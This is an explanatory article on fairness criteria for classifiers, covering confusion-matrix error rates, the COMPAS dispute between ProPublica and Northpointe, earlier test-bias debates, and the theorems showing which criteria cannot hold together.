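# Equal error rates across demographic groups: fairness criteria for classifiers, their main results and their limits

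## Classifiers, errors and groups

A classifier is a rule, usually a computer program that has learned from past records, for sorting people into two classes, such as patients who probably have a disease and those who probably don't. Every classifier makes mistakes, and one sex or ethnic group may get more false alarms or more missed cases than another, even if the program is never given anyone's sex or ethnicity. Several fairness criteria require some rate of error, or the overall rate of correct answers, to be the same in every group. The best known, equalised odds, requires every group to have the same rate of false alarms and the same rate of missed cases. Research on these criteria grew quickly after 2016, when a news organisation and a software company, both using correct figures, disagreed in public over whether a tool in American courts was biased.

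### From a score to an error rate

The outcome, or label, is what the classifier is meant to predict. Data sets code it as 1 (positive) or 0 (negative). A positive outcome can be undesirable, as in cancer screening, where it means the patient has cancer. Data sets also contain only the outcomes that somebody recorded, so a tool for predicting crime, for instance, usually has to use arrest records as a proxy.

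Most classifiers first give each person a score that ranks people by how likely the positive outcome seems. Somebody then chooses a threshold, and everyone who scores above it counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more of the people who really have the positive outcome but also causes more false alarms, and a higher one does the opposite. Error rates therefore depend on both the score and the threshold, and people who argue about a tool's error rates are sometimes really arguing about where to set the threshold.

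Once the outcomes are known, each person falls into one of four categories. A true positive (TP) is someone classified as positive whose outcome is positive, and a false positive (FP) is someone classified as positive whose outcome is negative. True negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN) are people classified as negative whose outcomes are negative and positive, respectively. The confusion matrix is the table of these four counts. The matrices below are for two invented groups of 1,000 people each. Half of group A and a fifth of group B have the positive outcome.

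| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
| False positives | 100 | 160 |
| True negatives | 400 | 640 |

The rates that fairness criteria compare are all fractions built from these counts.

| Rate | How to calculate it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
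| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 80% | 80% |
| Share classified positive | (TP + FP) / everyone | 50% | 32% |

The denominator of the FPR is the number of people whose outcome is negative, while that of the PPV is the number of people the classifier called positive. Both include the false positives. In group B, the same 160 false positives make up 20% of the 800 people with a negative outcome and 50% of the 320 people classified as positive.

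The classifier treats the two groups equally in one respect, since people with the same outcome face the same risk of being misclassified whether they belong to A or B. But a positive classification is correct 80% of the time in group A and only 50% of the time in group B. Accuracy is also equal, with 200 mistakes in each group, but the types of mistake differ. Group A has 100 missed cases and 100 false alarms, while group B has 40 missed cases and 160 false alarms.

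Calibration concerns the score itself, before anyone applies a threshold. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) define a score as calibrated within groups if, in each group, a share *s* of the people with score *s* have the positive outcome. For example, among people with a score of 0.3, 30% of the men and 30% of the women should turn out positive. Suppose the classifier above gave a score of 0.8 to everyone it called positive. That score would be correct for group A but much too high for group B, where the true share is 0.5.

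### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, built it on more than 100 factors, including age, sex and criminal history but not race. In May 2016, the US news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation into how such scores inform decisions about who goes free at every stage of the criminal process, starting with bond amounts. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

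A companion piece, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to the county's criminal records. The positive outcome was a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some other minor matters. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica set the threshold just above 4, so medium and high scores both counted as positive classifications. Its error analysis covered 7,214 defendants, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

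COMPAS had rated 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest as medium or high risk, an FPR of 45%. For white defendants, the figure was 349 out of 1,488, or 23%. The false negative rate, the share of defendants with a new arrest whom the tool had rated as low risk, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. Both differences disadvantaged Black defendants.

Northpointe responded in July 2016 with a different fraction, the share of defendants rated medium or high who had a new arrest. It was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a judge could read such a rating in nearly the same way whatever the defendant's race. An equal PPV in every group is called predictive parity, and Northpointe considered it the test that mattered.

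Others defended the tool on the grounds that it was calibrated. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, 2016) reanalysed ProPublica's data and found that the rates of new arrest for white and Black defendants were 29% and 35% in the low-risk category, 53% and 56% in the medium one, and 73% and 75% in the high one. Adding race to a model that predicted arrest from the score, age and sex made no significant difference. In the Washington Post that October, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (*A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, 2016) reported that among defendants who scored 7, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

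This is calibration in a looser sense than the definition above. A COMPAS score of 7 is a rank, not a probability of 70%, so it doesn't specify a rate of new arrests for the outcomes to match. The defenders checked whether people with the same score were rearrested at the same rate in both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) calls this weaker property "calibration" and finds that COMPAS approximately has it.

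Flores and colleagues also disputed ProPublica's error rates. They objected that ProPublica had reduced COMPAS's three risk categories to two by counting medium risk as high. The objection to the method is fair, but their own recalculation does little to remove the disparity. When only the high category counted as positive, the FPR fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap shrank from 20 to 9 percentage points, but the ratio grew from about two to nearly three. The FNRs rose to 62% for Black defendants and 80% for white defendants. Chouldechova also found substantial gaps at the higher threshold.

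ProPublica stood by its findings, partly on the ground that a test can look unbiased to the judge who uses it and biased to the defendant who receives the score. Its reply also shows how easy it is to confuse the denominators. ProPublica wrote that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants" were misclassified, against 23% of comparable white defendants. But 45% is the share of Black defendants *without a new arrest* whom the tool rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of Black defendants (805 of 2,174) and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so the share misclassified was higher for white defendants.

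There was a real mistake in the data, though neither side noticed it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had properly dropped defendants whom it could not follow for two years if they had no new arrest, but had kept them if they did. That left 998 people too many with a positive outcome and pushed the overall base rate up from 36% to 45%. Dropping them changes some of the disputed figures and leaves others almost alone:

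| | Black, ProPublica's data | White, ProPublica's data | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% | 28% | 49% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% | 62% | 69% |

The correction doesn't change the FPR, which is calculated only from people without a new arrest, because it removes none of them. The FNR hardly changes because the 998 extra people had much the same mix of low and higher scores as the other defendants with a new arrest. The PPV falls by 8 to 10 points because it depends on how common new arrests are among the defendants. The error therefore affected Northpointe's case more than ProPublica's. Correcting it widens the gap in PPV from about 4 points to about 6, but that is still far smaller than the gap in FPR, so the dispute remains.

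The legal scholar Sandra Mayson wrote in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that ProPublica and Northpointe were both right and were emphasising different measures of equality. Checking the figures more carefully therefore could not settle the dispute. It was still unclear how a tool could come so close to equality on one measure and miss it so widely on another, and whether any tool could have satisfied both sides. Chouldechova and, separately, Kleinberg and colleagues studied the second question mathematically.

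Both camps assumed that a new arrest was the right outcome to count. Mayson calls arrest a poor proxy for crime, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods, or bias in the decision to arrest, could produce more arrests of Black people than of white people who commit the same offence. If so, some of the "true" positives partly reflect where the police were looking, which distorts every rate in the table.

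### Fixed groups

All of these comparisons use groups chosen beforehand. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, formally define each person's group as one value from a set {*g*₁, …, *g*ₖ}. They mostly have race in mind, but the set could equally describe gender or another protected attribute, meaning a trait that discrimination law singles out. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, similarly describes the field's early criteria as constraints across groups that share a sensitive attribute such as race, gender or age.

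A list of demographic groups is short, puts each person in exactly one group, and can be written without seeing the classifier's errors. The last property makes a gap in error rates between groups informative. If the groups could be drawn afterwards, someone could create a group made up of all the false positives, and its FPR would be 100%. Every classifier that produces false positives would fail that test, so failing it would show only that the classifier makes errors.

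The choice of groups to compare limits which disparities an analysis can find. ProPublica took each defendant's race from the sheriff's records, which distinguished Black, white, Hispanic, Asian and Native American defendants and put 343 people under "Other". Nearly all of the argument that followed concerned Black and white defendants. Chouldechova's analysis, for example, covers the 6,150 defendants in those two groups and excludes the other 1,064. Yet according to Mayson, the legal scholar Melissa Hamilton found even greater disparities between Hispanic and white defendants in the same data.

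Black and white defendants with a high-risk rating reoffended at nearly the same rate, but men and women did not. ProPublica estimated that 61% of men with that rating reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women, so the rating overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

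## Choosing which error rate to equalise

ProPublica compared people who had the same outcome, but several rates can be compared this way. The main criteria are easiest to tell apart as formulas. In these formulas, *Y* is the outcome, *Ŷ* the classification, *S* the score and *G* the group. Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *g*) is the share classified positive among members of group *g* whose outcome is negative, and E[ ] is an average. Each criterion requires the quantity beside its name to be the same in every group.

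- **Equalised odds:** Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *g*) and Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *g*), which are the FPR and the TPR.
- **Equal opportunity:** Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *g*), the TPR alone.
- **Accuracy parity:** Pr(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *G* = *g*), the share of correct classifications.
- **Balance for the positive class:** E[*S* | *Y* = 1, *G* = *g*], the average score of people with a positive outcome.
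- **Balance for the negative class:** E[*S* | *Y* = 0, *G* = *g*], the average score of people with a negative outcome.

Hardt, Price and Srebro named equalised odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Kleinberg and colleagues introduced the two balance conditions, which apply to scores before anyone sets a threshold.

Two groups can pass a balance test and still have very different error rates, because the test compares average scores and not how the scores are spread. Suppose that, among people with a negative outcome, everyone in one group scores 0.3, while half of the other group score 0.1 and half score 0.5. Both averages are 0.3, but a threshold of 0.4 gives FPRs of 0% and 50%. Hardt and colleagues also define a stricter version of equalised odds for scores, which requires the whole distribution of scores among people with the same outcome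 to match across groups. Every threshold then produces equal error rates.

### Who suffers each error

Whom a criterion protects depends on which outcome counts as positive.

| | Positive outcome | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | New arrest if released | Court detains someone who would have stayed out of trouble | Court releases someone who harms a victim |
| Lending | Repayment | Lender loses money and the borrower falls into default | Applicant who would have repaid gets no loan |
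| Diagnosis | Disease | Healthy patient goes through more tests | Ill patient goes without treatment |

In diagnosis, equal opportunity gives ill patients in every group the same chance of detection. In lending, it gives applicants who would repay the same chance of a loan. But in bail, an equal TPR means that the court detains the same share of future offenders in each group. That matters to potential victims but does not help defendants whom the court detains needlessly, who need an equal FPR instead. The literature also defines equal opportunity inconsistently. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes it as equality of *false positive* rates, which fits the original idea only if default, not repayment, is the positive outcome.

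False positives and false negatives rarely do equal harm. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, judge a missed cancer to be much worse than a false alarm, which only leads to more checks. For credit cards, they think that refusing people who deserve credit does more harm than lending to people who can't repay. A lender would probably rank these the other way round, because it counts its own losses rather than the applicants'. In a study of credit scores by Hardt and colleagues, the lender makes money only on applicants with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, so a bad loan costs it about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as turning away a good customer.

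Accuracy parity ignores the difference between false positives and false negatives, since it counts them together. Take two groups of 1,000 people, half of whom have the positive outcome. A classifier makes 100 mistakes in each group, so its accuracy is 90% in both. If all the mistakes in the first group are false positives and all those in the second are false negatives, the FPRs are 20% and 0%, and the FNRs are 0% and 20%. In a bail system, all the needless detentions would be in the first group and all the mistaken releases in the second. COMPAS was a milder case. Its accuracy was similar for Black and white defendants, but its FPR was higher for Black defendants and its FNR was higher for white defendants.

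### The testing debate of the 1960s and 1970s

Most of these criteria are decades older than the dispute over COMPAS. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace them to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when researchers began to ask whether school and employment tests discriminated against Black candidates.

T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service, a test maker, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. She used a regression line, which predicts later performance, such as college grades, from test scores. She called a test biased against a group if the line fitted to everyone consistently underpredicted the performance of that group's members. She compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of such bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than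 they earned.

Critics objected that Cleary's definition ignored false positives and false negatives, whose rates can differ between groups when base rates do. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed a criterion for how a test is used, rather than for the test itself. It requires the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, to be the same in every group. In confusion-matrix terms, this ratio is (TP + FP) / (TP + FN). The invented classifier for groups A and B satisfies equalised odds but fails Thorndike's criterion, with ratios of 1 and 1.6.

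Richard Darlington expressed the rival ideas of fairness in one notation the same year, using correlations between group, test score and outcome. The ideas differ on how strongly the score may correlate with the group when, for example, the outcome has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with the test score.

| Criterion | Permitted correlation of score with group | In this example |
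|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | group–outcome ÷ score–outcome | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | group–outcome | 0.2 |
| Darlington's third | group–outcome × score–outcome | 0.1 |
| Darlington's fourth | zero | 0 |

The third criterion is equivalent to equalised odds for scores if all the variables follow a joint normal distribution, and the fourth is close to statistical parity. If a test is less accurate, its scores may differ more between groups under Cleary's criterion but must differ less under the third. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to the group, an early result similar to the incompatibility theorems of 2016.

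In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed the criterion now called equal opportunity, under which people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. Robert Linn described predictive parity in the same year without endorsing it. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered requiring both equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates, which is now called equalised odds. They rejected the combination, partly because they thought it required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that it does not. Groups A and B, for example, have equal true positive and true negative rates but different base rates.

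Research on such criteria then almost stopped. By the mid-1970s several participants had concluded that each criterion expressed a different set of values and that nobody could choose among them on statistical grounds. Petersen and Novick wanted to replace the criteria with an explicit calculation of social benefits. In 2001, Cole wrote that thirty years of work had produced no analysis that could "unequivocally indicate fairness or unfairness".

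Test makers still compare people who are alike in the relevant respect, but on a smaller scale. They check whether people of equal ability from different groups have the same chance of answering a given question correctly. If the chances differ, they examine the question and may drop it.

### The case for equalised odds, and its authors' own limit

Hardt and colleagues revived the idea as an alternative to statistical parity, which even a perfect predictor can violate. If 50% of one group and 20% of another will repay a loan, a lender who foresees every outcome approves those shares and so violates statistical parity. The same lender satisfies equalised odds, because the TPR is 100% and the FPR 0% in both groups. Better prediction therefore makes equalised odds easier to meet.

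The other argument is that equal opportunity gives lenders a reason to improve their predictions. A lender who maximises profit has little reason to learn how to assess a small group, and may refuse most of its members, including many who would repay. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of good borrowers in that group as in any other. If the lender can't tell who they are, it must lower the group's threshold and accept more defaults. The lender then bears the cost of poor prediction and, unlike the applicants, can pay for better data. In the credit-score data, equal opportunity left the lender with 92.8% of the maximum profit and equalised odds with 80.2%, since equalised odds also stops the lender from exploiting its more accurate information about white applicants.

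This argument is strongest where the decision maker bears the losses from the additional errors. A bank loses money on a bad loan, though the borrower also faces fees and a damaged credit record. In bail, if someone released in error commits a crime, the victim is not the court or the company that sells the risk score, so they have much less incentive to improve the predictions.

Hardt and colleagues also proved a limit on what their criterion can detect. The criterion uses only the joint statistics of outcome, group and prediction, and two very different situations can produce the same statistics. Let the group *G* and the outcome *Y* each be 1 or −1, with *Y* = 1 for repayment.

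In the first story, group membership *G* directly affects repayment *Y*, so 88% of one group and 12% of the other repay. Each applicant has a financial record *X*, which equals *Y* plus random noise. The best predictor is *X* + *G*, which adds a bonus or a penalty for the applicant's group. Using *X* alone satisfies equalised odds, because *X* is related to the group only through repayment.

In the second story, the group affects income, and income alone determines the chance of repayment. The best predictor therefore uses income and ignores the group. This predictor violates equalised odds, and to satisfy the criterion the lender would have to subtract *G* from each applicant's income.

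By design, the outcome, group, best score and equalised-odds score have the same joint distribution in both stories. Suppose two applicants, one from each group, have best scores of 1.5 and −0.5. Their chances of repaying are 95% and 27% in both stories. In the first, they have the same financial record, and the lender marks one of them down for belonging to a group. In the second, they have different incomes and the lender ignores their groups. Equalised odds requires the lender to score the two applicants equally in both stories, which looks like removing a prejudice in the first and adding a group-based correction in the second. No test that uses only the joint distribution can tell the stories apart, because that requires knowing what the features mean and what causes what.

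Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness, and they don't treat a pass as proof of fairness. Passing more criteria doesn't prove fairness either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that whenever two groups' data differ, an algorithm that satisfies every criterion on a finite checklist still violates some other criterion. The paper counts any statistical difference between the groups as a possible violation, including differences that few people would call unfair. The theorem therefore rules out certifying fairness with a finite checklist, but it doesn't show that every algorithm is unfair.

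### The objection from risk distributions

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that error rates are the wrong thing to compare. They start from each person's risk, the probability of the positive outcome given everything the decision maker can observe. In a simple model of bail, preventing a crime has a benefit *b* and detaining someone has a cost *c*. Detaining a person with risk *r* has an expected benefit of *rb*, so it is worthwhile when *r* is greater than *c*/*b*. If the benefit is twice the cost, the threshold is 50%. Applying this threshold to everyone holds all defendants to the same standard.

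Even so, error rates can differ widely. For example, suppose groups C and D each have 1,000 defendants. In each group, half the defendants have a 10% risk. The other half have a 60% risk in group C and a 90% risk in group D. The court knows these risks exactly and detains everyone above 50%.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants below the threshold | 500 at 10% | 500 at 10% |
| Defendants above the threshold | 500 at 60% | 500 at 90% |
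| Base rate | 35% | 50% |
| FPR | 200 of 650, or 31% | 50 of 500, or 10% |
| FNR | 50 of 350, or 14% | 50 of 500, or 10% |

The court detains half of each group by the same rule, yet group C's FPR is three times group D's. To lower group C's FPR to group D's 10%, the court would have to release about 338 of the 500 people in group C who have a 60% risk. It could instead raise group D's FPR to match group C's by detaining about 115 people in group D who have a 10% risk. The gap arises because the FPR depends on how far above the threshold people's risks are, even when the court holds both groups to the same threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

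Corbett-Davies and Goel find the same pattern in the Broward County data, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. With a common risk threshold of 25%, Black defendants have the higher FPR. The least harmful way to equalise the rates is to detain Black defendants above a risk of 31% and white defendants above 17%. (The paper prints these two thresholds the wrong way round, as is clear from its comments on them.) White defendants would then face too strict a standard. If most victims live in the same community as the offender, the lenient standard for Black defendants would harm Black communities.

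FPRs can also become equal for bad reasons. When Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made the risk estimates for Black defendants less accurate, the FPRs became equal only once those estimates were barely better than guesses. Heavier policing can also lower a group's FPR. Suppose the police arrested another 1,000 Black people for minor offences, and COMPAS correctly rated all of them low risk. The FPR for Black defendants in ProPublica's data would fall from 45% to 29% without benefiting the defendants already in the data.

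How widely the objection applies depends on the information used to estimate risk, because a risk is exact only relative to that information. The 500 people in group C with a 60% risk could be a mixture of 312 or 313 people at 90% and the rest at 10%, whom the court can't tell apart because it has poor data on their group. With better data, it would release everyone at 10%, and group C's FPR would drop from 31% to about 5%. The original gap would then reflect an avoidable disadvantage, as the incentive argument for equalised odds supposes. Broward County doesn't look like such a case, because the estimates separated people with and without a new violent arrest about equally well among Black and white defendants. But that finding comes from one data set and relies on arrest records that may be biased.

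### Can unequal error rates be fair?

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Hedden (2021) takes the objection further. He imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then go at random into one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the label as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, each room has 10 heads among 20 people.

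| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Average score, positive outcome | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, negative outcome | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The algorithm violates every equal-performance criterion, although the base rates are equal. Yet it ignores the rooms and makes the best possible predictions, so Hedden concludes that none of these criteria is necessary for fairness. Calibration within groups is the only criterion considered that the example does not rule out.

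This counterexample refutes the claim that equal error rates are necessary for fairness, but it has less bearing on race or sex. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply written with Viganò, Heitz and Loi, who argue that predictions about people are morally different because a coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas a person's risk score is based on what happened to other people with similar records. Hedden's partial answer is that someone could also assign real defendants to two rooms at random, and a recidivism score might then have different error rates in the two rooms without being unfair to either group. But if each room held thousands of people, random assignment would make the error rates almost equal. A large gap between large groups therefore suggests that group membership is connected to people's circumstances or to the data about them, and the example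 excludes any such connection. Hedden accepts this difference and accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, considers a complaint from someone who has suffered a false positive. A teacher grades papers that deserve either an A or a B. Section 1 of the course has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. In each section, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, so 2 of the 20 A papers in section 1 wrongly get a B, compared with 4 of the 10 in section 2. Filbert, an A student in section 2, complains that A students there were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as those in section 1. Long replies that Filbert may object to the mistake but has no further complaint about how section 2 was treated.

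That is right only if the teacher responds to nothing but the paper, which the numbers don't establish. In that case, Filbert's paper would have received the same grade in either section, and the two rates could differ this much only if the A papers in section 2 are harder to recognise. If the A papers are equally good and equally clear in both sections, something about the section has influenced the grading, and Filbert is right. The figures also imply that 90% of the As in section 1 are deserved but only 60% of those in section 2, so the grades differ in meaning more than Long suggests by calling them calibrated.

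Long argues more generally that fairness depends on thresholds. A decision maker should set them according to how bad each error is, and may use different ones for different groups if, for example, detention does more damage to Black defendants and their communities. Equalising FPRs instead changes the thresholds because of the groups' risk distributions, regardless of anyone's interests. If a city used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of arrest, equal FPRs would make it harder for Black defendants to qualify. However, Long goes too far in claiming that the group with the higher base rate must have the higher FPR under a common threshold, since Group D has the higher base rate and the lower FPR.

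In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, while fairness mostly concerns how to treat people. Hellman prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In ProPublica's data, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and half the false negative rate for white defendants, so the tool's errors leaned towards detention for Black defendants and release for white defendants. Hellman regards such a difference as a reason to suspect biased data or an earlier injustice that the tool makes worse, not as unfairness in itself.

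The objection from risk distributions also applies to the ratio, which is about 2.2 in group C and 1 in group D even though the court treats equal risks equally. However, the ratio can still serve as a warning sign of problems that calibration misses. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by postcode. Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, so the scores are calibrated, but Black applicants mostly live in postcodes with more defaults and the bank refuses nearly all of them. Comparing the TPRs would show that the bank refused many Black applicants who would have repaid.

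### Matching the criterion to the case

The choice of error rate depends first on what entitles people to equal treatment, and people who disagree about that won't agree on a criterion, even with good data. A patient with cancer needs a diagnosis however unlikely the disease seemed beforehand, so it makes sense to compare ill patients across groups and equalise the TPR. The choice is harder for bail decisions. A defendant who would not have reoffended has a strong interest in release, which favours comparing FPRs, but the judge can act only on the risk visible at the time, which favours a common threshold.

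If error rates are the right comparison, the rate to equalise should be that of the error that does more serious harm. Equalised odds is appropriate when both errors do serious harm to the people being classified, and it constrains the decision maker more than equal opportunity does. Accuracy parity makes sense only if a false positive and a false negative are about equally bad. Exact equality is seldom necessary. Wu and colleagues suggest minimising the weighted sum of errors while keeping the difference between the groups' error rates within a tolerance, such as 5%.

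The remedy for a gap in error rates should depend on its cause. If the predictions are less informative for one group, the developer should look for better data before anyone adjusts a threshold. If an error does more harm to members of one group, that can justify a separate threshold, even if the error rates are equal. If the risk estimates are equally good across groups and errors do equal harm, a remaining gap is a weak reason to change the decisions, though it may be a strong reason to investigate why the groups face such different risks.

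Even a well-chosen rate counts errors without measuring their effects on people's lives. Two defendants detained by mistake each count as one false positive, even if one goes home the next day and the other loses a job. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the interests of decision makers, such as profit, and recommends measuring how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups.

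## Which criteria can hold together

The criteria compare different fractions of the same four counts, so fixing some of the fractions determines the others. If two groups have different base rates, most pairs of criteria can hold together only in special cases, whatever algorithm or person produces the scores.

| Combination | When it can hold despite unequal base rates |
|---|---|
| Equalised odds and predictive parity | The classifier makes no false positives or finds no true positives |
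| Calibration within groups and balance for both classes | The score predicts every outcome perfectly |
| Equalised odds and statistical parity | TPR equals FPR, so the classification is unrelated to the outcome |
| Equalised odds and accuracy parity | FPR equals FNR |
| Calibration within groups and equal average scores | Never |
| Calibration within groups and balance for one class | Sometimes, usually at the price of less informative scores for one group |

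### Predictive parity and equal error rates

Chouldechova derived the first conflict from the confusion matrix. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The classifier finds TP = (1 − FNR) · *pN* of the people with a positive outcome, and wrongly flags FP = FPR · (1 − *p*)*N* of the others. Since PPV = TP / (TP + FP), it follows that FP = TP · (1 − PPV)/PPV. Substituting the first two expressions and dividing by (1 − *p*)*N* gives

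FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

A group's false positive rate is its odds of a positive outcome multiplied by two factors, one that depends only on the positive predictive value (PPV) and one that depends only on the false negative rate (FNR). If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must therefore differ in the same ratio as their odds.

In the invented groups from the first section, the base rate is 50% in A and 20% in B, so the odds are 1 and 0.25. Suppose the PPV and TPR are both 80% in each group. The FPR is then 1 · 0.25 · 0.8 = 20% in A, but 0.25 · 0.25 · 0.8 = 5% in B. The original classifier made 160 false positives in group B, and predictive parity would allow only 40. Group B also can't keep its FPR of 20% and reach a PPV of 80% by finding more true positives, because it would need 640 of them and only 200 people in the group have a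 positive outcome.

In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest, so the odds of a new arrest were 1.04 and 0.64. If COMPAS had had equal PPVs and TPRs for both groups, its FPR would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The actual ratio was 1.9. COMPAS's PPV was slightly higher for Black defendants, which multiplies the ratio by 0.85, and so was its TPR (72% against 52%), which multiplies it by 1.38. Unequal base rates therefore account for most of the disparity in FPR. With Barenstein's corrected base rates of 43% and 30%, the odds alone produce a ratio of about 1.8.

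These results hold whether or not arrests are a good measure of crime. If heavier policing has inflated the recorded base rate for Black defendants, the identity still holds for the recorded outcomes, and the inflated base rate gives a tool with predictive parity a higher FPR or a lower TPR for those defendants.

Matsui Smola and Smola note that when base rates differ, the conflict disappears not only under perfect prediction but also whenever the classifier makes no false positives. For example, a test that finds 60% of the ill patients in each group and makes no false positives has equal TPRs, equal FPRs and a PPV of 100% in both groups.

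### Calibration and balance

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns scores instead of yes-or-no classifications. Balance for the two classes requires every group to have the same average score among people with a positive outcome, and the same average score among people with a negative one.

Calibration determines the group's overall average. If 100 people have a score of 0.3, their scores add up to 30, and calibration means that 30 of them have the positive outcome. The same holds at every other score, so the scores in the whole group add up to the number of people with a positive outcome. Dividing by the size of the group shows that the average score equals the base rate *p*. The average is also a mixture of *y* and *x*, so

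*p* = *p* · *y* + (1 − *p*) · *x*, or equivalently *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) · (1 − *y*).

Suppose two groups share the same *x* and *y* but have different base rates. In each group, *x* must equal 1 − *y* multiplied by that group's odds of a positive outcome. Because the odds differ, this is possible only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so everyone with a positive outcome must score exactly 1 and everyone with a negative outcome exactly 0.

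Suppose 50% of group A and 20% of group B have a positive outcome. If a calibrated score averages 0.8 for the people with a positive outcome in each group, it must average 0.2 for the others in A and 0.05 for the others in B. Using each person's group to calculate the scores doesn't help, because the proof applies however they are calculated. Kleinberg and colleagues apply the result to a medical test for carriers of a disease that is more common among women than men. Unless the test is perfect, its risk estimates must be miscalibrated for at least one sex, or the average estimate must differ between healthy women and healthy men or between female and male carriers.

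Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions, but don't guarantee it. Giving everyone the base rate as a score satisfies them but is useless for telling people apart. The most accurate score may still violate balance, as it does in Hedden's two rooms of coins, where both base rates are 50%. If people with identical records must receive identical scores, deciding whether any informative score satisfies all three conditions is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method.

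COMPAS is calibrated only in the looser sense that a given score corresponds to the same rate of new arrests in both groups. The conflict remains under this looser definition. Matsui Smola and Smola consider a score that has this property and also has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome. Replacing each score with the share of people at that score who have the positive outcome makes it calibrated and keeps it balanced, so by the proof above the new score must be perfect.

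### Statistical parity and accuracy parity

Statistical parity compares the share of each group that the classifier calls positive, which is *p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR. Under equalised odds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so the difference between their shares is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) · (TPR − FPR).

If two groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), their selection rates are equal only if their base rates are equal or TPR = FPR. In the second case, applicants who will repay a loan are no more likely to get one than those who won't, as if the lender chose at random.

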